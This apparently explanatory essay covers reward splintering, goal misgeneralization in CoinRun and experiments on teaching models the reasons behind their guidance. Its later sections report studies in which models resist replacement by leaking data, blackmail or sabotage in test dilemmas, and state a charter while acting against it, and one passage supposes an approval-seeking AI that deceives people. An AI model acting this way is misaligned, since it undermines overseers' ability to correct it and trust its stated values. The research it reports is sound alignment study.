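A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a refinement of M if it covers everything the old one did and predicts at least as well. Formally, a map q must match some or all of the new environments with old ones and leave no old environment out. When we use q to translate the new predictions into the old terms, they must be at least as good as those of Q, by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. The van der Waals equation, for example, allows for the space that a gas's molecules take up, which differs from one gas to another. Here q ignores this difference, so a litre of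 nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure both correspond to the same litre of gas in the old model.

Now suppose an AI system has a reward function R, which scores environments in the old model. Armstrong calls a new reward function R* a refactoring of R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that q matches with an old one. All refactorings therefore agree about the old cases. They can disagree only about environments that have no match in the old model, and the equation puts no limit on what they say there. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, roughly those that are simple to state in terms of the new features. The refinement splinters the reward if there is not exactly one of these.

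Without this restriction, every reward would splinter. "Count the red objects" and "count the red objects except the one that arrives next Tuesday" give the same score until Tuesday. But the restriction depends heavily on what counts as "natural", and Armstrong admits that his definition contains weaselly terms. A finer model does not have to splinter a reward. If the goal is to keep a gas at a certain pressure, the van der Waals equation changes how to achieve it but not what counts as success.

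Whether a reward splinters can also depend on the order in which a system learns things. Suppose its reward is the number of red objects, and every red object in its training examples is a cube. If the system meets a wider range of objects while colour is the only feature in its model, the reward will keep counting red objects, even after shape becomes a feature. If shape becomes a feature first, while all the red objects it has met are cubes, then "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" are equally natural, and the reward splinters. Armstrong recommends comparing each new model directly with the one from training, so that the order of learning does not hide a choice that somebody ought to make. Order matters in the same way in LaPorte's story of the space travellers and heavy water.

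It is unclear how much the formal theory adds. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that it might be too general and that he didn't know whether it was useful except as an aid to thinking. He concedes in his slides that it does not make changes of model easy to understand, and *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* notes that his later posts drop one of the three components. The definitions do help locate the difficulty, which is that old cases do not determine which of the natural refactorings to choose, so the choice requires a further reason.

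### Honour and happiness

Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. At various times, honour has included a good reputation, personal integrity, chastity, the right to go before others and a readiness to take revenge. Someone raised in a culture of honour would probably have thought of it as one definite thing. Today we can describe a person with great integrity and a terrible reputation, and we would not know which of the two Homer's AI should increase. Armstrong rules out having Homer use modern concepts instead, because those will splinter too. He asks how Homer could have prepared the goal for changes that no one could foresee.

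Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to splinter. The happy people we know mostly have friends, reasonable health, some freedom and worthwhile things to do. They also have biological brains and remember yesterday. Some features we associate with happiness already occur separately. A person with paralysed facial muscles, for instance, can be happy without smiling. It is harder to say whether a person who can no longer form new memories is happy, or whether a program that only prints "I am happy" for ever is. Armstrong would include the person and exclude the program, but he regards this as a choice about the concept rather than a discovery. He still thinks some choices are clearly better than others, and that statues of smiling people, for example, should not count as happy.

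The choice of successor matters more for a goal than for a description. Astronomers could reclassify Pluto without affecting it. Similarly, if psychologists decide that people who cannot form new memories have some state other than happiness, they change only how they classify those people. But the same decision would let an AI system with the goal of increasing happiness sacrifice these people's well-being whenever that makes somebody else happier.

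In the interview, Armstrong said that an old concept sometimes has "one real inheritor" and sometimes has several. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether physicists could have adapted energy and inertial mass to relativity in many ways, Armstrong said not really. Physicists' long disagreement over the two relativistic versions of mass suggests otherwise. Armstrong then suggested that concepts in physics may seem to have a single successor only because people have discarded the others.

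The same doubt applies to his favourite example of success. He thinks votes for women follow fairly directly from the statement that all men are created equal, even though the people who wrote it didn't intend that. But many of them would have extended the statement differently, and this extension seems direct partly because we live with its result.

### Two features that were always equal

The following illustration uses invented values. Suppose a system learns its goal from pictures of people. Feature *a* is 1 if the word "happy" appears on the picture and 0 if it does not, and feature *b* is 1 if the person is smiling and 0 otherwise. In every past case *a* and *b* were equal, and the reward was 1 when both were 1 and 0 when both were 0. At least four simple rewards fit this record perfectly:

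| Reward | *a* = *b* = 0 | *a* = *b* = 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The smaller of *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The mean of *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A frowning person under the word "happy" therefore scores 1, 0, 0 or 0.5, depending on the reward. Another million pictures of the old kind would not help choose among the four rewards, because all of them would fit those pictures too. The reward 2*a* − *b* would also fit, even though it penalizes a smile.

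These differences affect what the system does. Suppose it can produce either ten pictures with the word alone or four with both the word and a smile. The ten pictures score higher under the first and last rewards in the table, and the four score higher under the other two. Armstrong has proposed measuring how badly a reward has splintered by comparing two scores. The first is the weighted average of the best scores the system can get by pursuing each candidate reward separately, and the second is the best score it can get on a weighted mixture of the candidates. If *a* and *b* have equal weight and the system can produce only one picture, with either the word or a smile, each candidate can reach 1 by itself but the mixture can reach only 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If the system can also produce a picture with both, the mixture reaches 1, the gap disappears, and there is no need to choose between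 the rewards.

Armstrong got this example from his work on image classifiers, which he says taught him something about where the candidates come from. If a program learns to tell a vertical pair of zeros from a vertical pair of ones, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. The program could equally well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other details. New pictures show which of these details matter, even without labels. If some contain a zero above a one, the important choice is between top and bottom. Similarly, an animal with only one of the two organs would be needed to separate "creature with a heart" from "creature with a kidney".

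### New inputs and new features

A reader objected in an online reply that Armstrong was treating two different events as one. Suppose a program learns to recognise cats and dogs from pictures of black cats and white dogs, and relies on colour. It will probably misclassify a white cat, but its features and probabilities will not have changed. The program has met an unfamiliar input, whereas model splintering, as the reader understood it, happens when a learning system changes its own features.

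Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a method for handling one situation might well help with the other. The reader replied that the two situations call for different precautions. Engineers can avoid unfamiliar inputs by controlling the system's surroundings or having it detect when these have changed, but they have to alter the learning system itself to avoid harmful changes of features. Armstrong was more interested in what a system could do once it was already in difficulty, and the reader agreed that the remedies might then be much the same. In the later interview, Armstrong put all such changes "on a continuum", with a car painted a new colour at one end and a completely new ontology at the other.

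The reader's distinction matters most for noticing the problem. By Armstrong's definition, the candidates differ only in environments outside the old model, so a new feature does no harm until a new kind of case turns up. But the system may miss a new kind of case if it lacks the feature that would show the case is new. The program that relies on colour would classify the white cat as a dog without generating a second candidate. New cases and new features have also split people's concepts. Astronomers found new objects near Pluto, and Damour found a new property in stones that people had owned for years.

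Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also report that features split, but in a different sense. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many components, or latents, only a few of which are active at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas, and *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that making the autoencoder larger makes this worse. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that accurate reconstruction makes splitting unavoidable when a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that may be active together. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting to a training objective that rewards using the fewest latents for each sample separately, and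 reduces it by making the choice of latents more consistent across samples. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) finds that the answer depends on the measure of similarity, because two latents can represent the same direction in the network's activity and never be active together. Its idealised model of a split divides the old latent's weight among its successors according to how strongly each is active, which is a little like de Blanc's way of dividing utility. These splits change only the analyst's description of the network, so the network and any goals it has stay the same.

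### Where an agent differs from a community

A splintered reward has much in common with a split concept:

| Community | Agent |
|---|---|
| A concept whose features always went together | A reward that several features fit equally well |
| A case in which the features separate | An environment in which the candidates give different scores |
| Successors with a claim to the word | Natural refactorings of the reward |
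| Keeping the word for one successor | Acting on one candidate |
| What people used the concept to achieve | No counterpart, unless somebody has recorded it |

The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make the agent's position harder. A community can keep two words and go on arguing, as planetary scientists have done for twenty years, but an agent has to act. On Field's theory of partial denotation, a sentence about mass can be neither true nor false. An agent can't leave its choice unsettled in the same way, because waiting also has consequences, and these too may score differently under different candidates.

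When one successor keeps a word, the others usually survive under new names, such as "isotope". But if an agent acts only on *a*, *b* stops affecting what the agent does instead of getting a new name.

An agent may also create cases that fit one successor concept but not another. Whales were always a small share of the animals that people called fish, and the word gave nobody a reason to breed more of them. But if writing "happy" on a picture is easier than making someone smile, a system that pursues *a* will fill its records with pictures of frowning people labeled "happy". Franklin and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For a community, the old concept may remain good enough for nearly every purpose, as Scharp says of truth, but a powerful agent could quickly make the exceptions common.

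Armstrong mainly suggests that an agent should become cautious when its reward splinters. It could pursue the smaller of *a* and *b*, which gives credit only where the candidates agree, or give each candidate diminishing returns, so that no amount of one makes up for having none of the other. He compares this to asking how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. Most people have no answer, but few of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or a world without people.

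However, caution can favour one successor over the other. Suppose *a* is now a person's own report of being happy, and *b* is still a smile. If the system uses the smaller of the two values, people with paralysed faces count for nothing, however happy they say they are. Filan raised another difficulty in the interview. Under one candidate, a high bank balance might always be good, while under another it is good only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and bad after that. Beyond that length the two candidates are exact opposites, so no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong admitted that combining candidates cautiously was a placeholder for a full method, but he thought a system could ignore sudden reversals unless it had evidence for them. When Filan kept asking how a program would know which candidates to ignore, Armstrong appealed to simplicity, to the fact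 that other human values don't reverse in this way, and to what people say about how they want their values to develop. Simplicity can rule out the reversal, but it cannot choose between *a* and *b*, which are equally simple. People's views about how to extend their values might help with that choice, but somebody has to put those views into the system.

Armstrong thinks choosing among the candidates is the smaller part of the problem. If a system is undecided between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy, he thinks most of the problem is already solved, because the right candidate is one of the two. Programmers could then tell it which one they meant. But he regards this as a stopgap for systems less capable than people. A system that could predict how people would answer each of its questions could choose its own goal by deciding what to ask.

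## Whether stating a purpose tells an AI how to extend a concept

Programmers who answer a system's questions one at a time settle only the splits it has already detected. Telling the system why they want the goal might also settle some questions that nobody had thought to ask. For example, a cook who sends someone out for flour and mentions that it is for bread has already settled which kind to buy. Experiments can partly determine whether this works for an AI system, and most of the relevant ones date from 2026.

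### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. An agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the monsters. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

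The agents might have been heading for the end wall, rather than for the coin or simply to the right. To test this, the researchers let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent kept going. But the part of the system that estimates future reward, which guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimates to positions just left of the wall. So two parts of the same system had extended the same goal differently.

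When researchers trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nobody had wanted colour to matter more than shape, so the result presumably reflects which feature was easier to learn.

Another game shows more clearly that the agents hadn't learned what the objects they collected were for. They earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Half the keys were now useless, and a person who knew what they were for would have stopped collecting them after getting enough to open every chest.

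More varied training helps. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a level that separates the coin from the right end hardly counts if there are few like it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains agents to reduce their worst regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Such a level then counts fully even if it is rare. This provably prevents goal misgeneralization under idealised training and makes it less common in practice. But the training still has to include some levels of this kind, so someone must have foreseen the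 split or included them by chance.

### Several readings of the same examples

Another approach is to have the system learn several goals that fit its training and choose among them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) does this for classifiers. If every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, one part of the program may learn to recognise the animal and another the ground. The method trains the parts to give different answers on new, unlabelled pictures, then uses a few labels to choose which part to use.

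Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let an agent that had trained with the coin at the right explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without giving it any reward. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to reaching the right end and getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person compared an image of success under each candidate and picked the correct one. They then tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

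| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate picked by a person | 71.70% |

The person's choice clearly helped, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because this agent trained further on the new kind of level and the ordinary agent did not.

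The person told the agent whether to pursue the coin or the right end of the level but gave no reason, so if later levels contained gold and silver coins, the agent would have to ask again.

Work published in 2026 makes the questions more efficient but does not remove the need for them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that always asks about the example whose label would rule out the most unintended readings, but the procedure has no worst-case guarantee. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that methods based on disagreement need examples from the new situation, which developers may not have in advance. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly rely on large amounts of varied data instead.

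### Armstrong's proposals

Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* gives a fuller list of what a system could do when a concept splits. The system would first have to detect the split, using the gap between its scores for the separate candidates and for their mixture. If the gap passed a threshold, the system could act cautiously or ask for advice. The most useful questions would distinguish between candidates that fit the examples well but are hard to satisfy together.

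These steps only defer the choice or pass it to someone else. A system that detects a split still has to decide what to do about it, and caution lets it act without choosing between the successors. When it asks, people may consult their purposes before answering, but the system receives only their answers. Armstrong suggests training the system on examples of honest and manipulative questions, to stop it from steering people's answers through what it asks. He concedes that a capable enough system could also influence how people label those examples, and would eventually have to rely on its own judgement.

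He also proposes examining why people think happiness is important, which uses purpose directly. They value it as an inner state, so when smiles and feelings don't match, the system should pursue the feelings. This gives the right result for people with paralysed faces, whom the previous section's cautious rule would have ignored.

Another proposal is to use people's preferences about how to extend their preferences, such as a preference for consistency, simplicity or respect for the individual. Respect for the individual may be part of what people wanted from the original goal, but almost any goal could meet the requirements of consistency and simplicity. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said one could start with particular values and fit them to these general preferences, or do the reverse, and that nobody really knew which would work better.

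A system might also infer a purpose that nobody has stated. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. Its two goals, enforcing the law and making people happy, never conflict in training. If they later conflict, the AI might notice that its programmers approved of both and treat the programmers' approval as the more general goal. But a system that pursues approval could deceive people to get more of it, so the inferred purpose may be worse than either of the original goals.

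### Guidance that gives reasons

The companies that build language models now write down reasons for much of what they want the models to do. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company's model, Claude, should think and behave. Anthropic generally prefers "good values and judgment" to strict rules. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate". Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them a checklist. It keeps some absolute prohibitions but tries to explain these too, because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them".

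OpenAI publishes its own guidance for its models, the Model Spec. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the differences between the 2025 Model Spec and Claude's constitution to two views of how to guide a model. One view is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule does not address. The other is that values are too vague to constrain a model in new situations, and that more detailed rules would work better.

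Any guidance written in advance has what Waismann called open texture. A concept splitting is one way a rule can stop giving a clear answer, though neither document is mainly about such splits.

### Testing whether reasons help

Researchers have published only a few experiments that compare training on reasons with training on examples or rules alone. In the experiment closest to the case of a split concept, Li and colleagues added a stage between a model's general training on text and its training on sample conversations. In this stage, the model learned from artificial documents about how it should behave and why. One copy of a small model got documents that explained its taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, while another got documents that explained the same taste by a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations, in which an assistant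 preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

Afterwards the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The conversations fitted both motives, so the documents must have caused the difference. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preference explicitly as a result of the value for this to work. This is good evidence that a stated reason can decide between two ways of extending a goal, at least in a small model with no strong reason to do otherwise.

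Li and colleagues also compared three guides containing the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the reasons for them, and the third was as long as the second but divided the rules into many subrules. The researchers then made each model a company's email agent, which discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Models sometimes reinterpreted their own rules to justify the harm, at these rates:

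| Guide | Qwen2.5 model | Qwen3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

The Decoder describes models that treated their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. The rule's writers were presumably thinking of drastic steps a model might take against others. Without a stated purpose, then, a model may supply one that suits it. Giving reasons made such reinterpretation rarer, even though an appeal to purpose helped a California court to count bees as fish. Subrules also helped, and specific guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

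*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas that offered chances to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a tenth as much text produced the same improvement when the text showed the assistant advising a *user* who faced a dilemma.

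Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The advice transcripts support this, because the model applied what it had learned to situations quite unlike those in its training. But transcripts with better reasoning may be better in other ways. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution. Those transcripts presumably still contained plenty of reasons, so bad or careless reasons may not help much.

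### When examples contradict the stated motive

The least encouraging results come from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They trained others on documents about a charter, loosely based on egalitarian principles, that gives each job to the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year and has further rules for ties. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

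The researchers tested a large model on cases where obeying the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, and it usually followed the motive in its documents. It obeyed the charter 90 per cent of the time after one set of documents and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time after the other. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the model obeyed the charter only 13 per cent of the time in the first case and chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time in the second.

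In CoinRun, a similar share of unusual examples had been enough to correct the agents' goal. In both experiments, a few cases that separated the candidates outweighed much more training that didn't separate them. This is dangerous if the unusual examples are mistakes. But if the trainers chose them deliberately, the examples may be better evidence of what the trainers want than the documents are, just as we learn more about people's priorities from what they do when two aims conflict than from how they describe either aim.

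More worryingly, the models that had switched to the cheapest crew still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points when one model learned from sample answers, but only 8 in one version of reinforcement learning, where the same model learned from rewards for its own attempts. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway, so a model that can state a purpose evidently may not follow it.

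The documents also only partly taught the models rules that the examples never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the later examples, and the documents raised compliance with them from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The charter is mostly a procedure, so a fuller explanation of why fairness matters might have worked better, but the experiment gives some idea of how much a description can achieve without examples.

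Results from two other companies differ. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and why they rejected the alternative. The effect tended to fade after the model learned to reason through problems, and the training made no clear difference in realistic tasks. But the documents were mostly fictional scenarios, not explanations of the model's own guidance. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which follows the method of Li and colleagues, reports that training Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on sample conversations gave it the intended traits, even in unfamiliar situations.

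### Reasons that are incomplete, conflict or split

Even if a system acts on the reasons it has, those reasons may be incomplete. If people value happiness as an inner state, the system should count the happiness of someone who cannot smile, but that reason doesn't settle whether to count the happiness of someone who cannot form new memories. People may also care whether happiness lasts or whether they can look back on it. They had no need to say so while everyone they called happy could remember yesterday. Lavoisier's purpose for "element" similarly left open how to treat small differences in chemical behaviour.

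Purposes can also conflict. The charter in the dispatch experiment does not mention price, and the crew it selected cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. As the extra cost rose, models that had learned the charter and seen no contrary examples kept choosing its crew about as often. A real shipping company might want fairness, but only up to a certain cost. Telling the model that the company values both fairness and profit would not be enough, because the model would also need to know how much of one to give up for the other. Anthropic found gaps of this kind when it tested models on scenarios that set values against each other. "Business effectiveness" and "social equity and justice" were among the values that needed more specific guidance.

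A stated reason can itself contain a concept that splits. Li and colleagues describe the first copy's motive as a preference for affordable, accessible things over expensive, scarce ones. Affordability and accessibility usually go together, but a rare wild mushroom may be free to anyone who finds one, and new cars are expensive but available everywhere. The researchers could explain that they want people with little money to have what they need, but "need" could split as well.

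This regress is less serious than it looks, because a reason only has to give a clear answer in the case that split the goal, not in every possible case. "Inner state" is an imprecise concept, but it clearly covers a feeling and not a smile. The difficult cases split both the goal and the reason, as loss of memory may do for happiness. The system then has to ask again, and it may learn more by asking about the reason than about the case, since the answer could settle other cases too.
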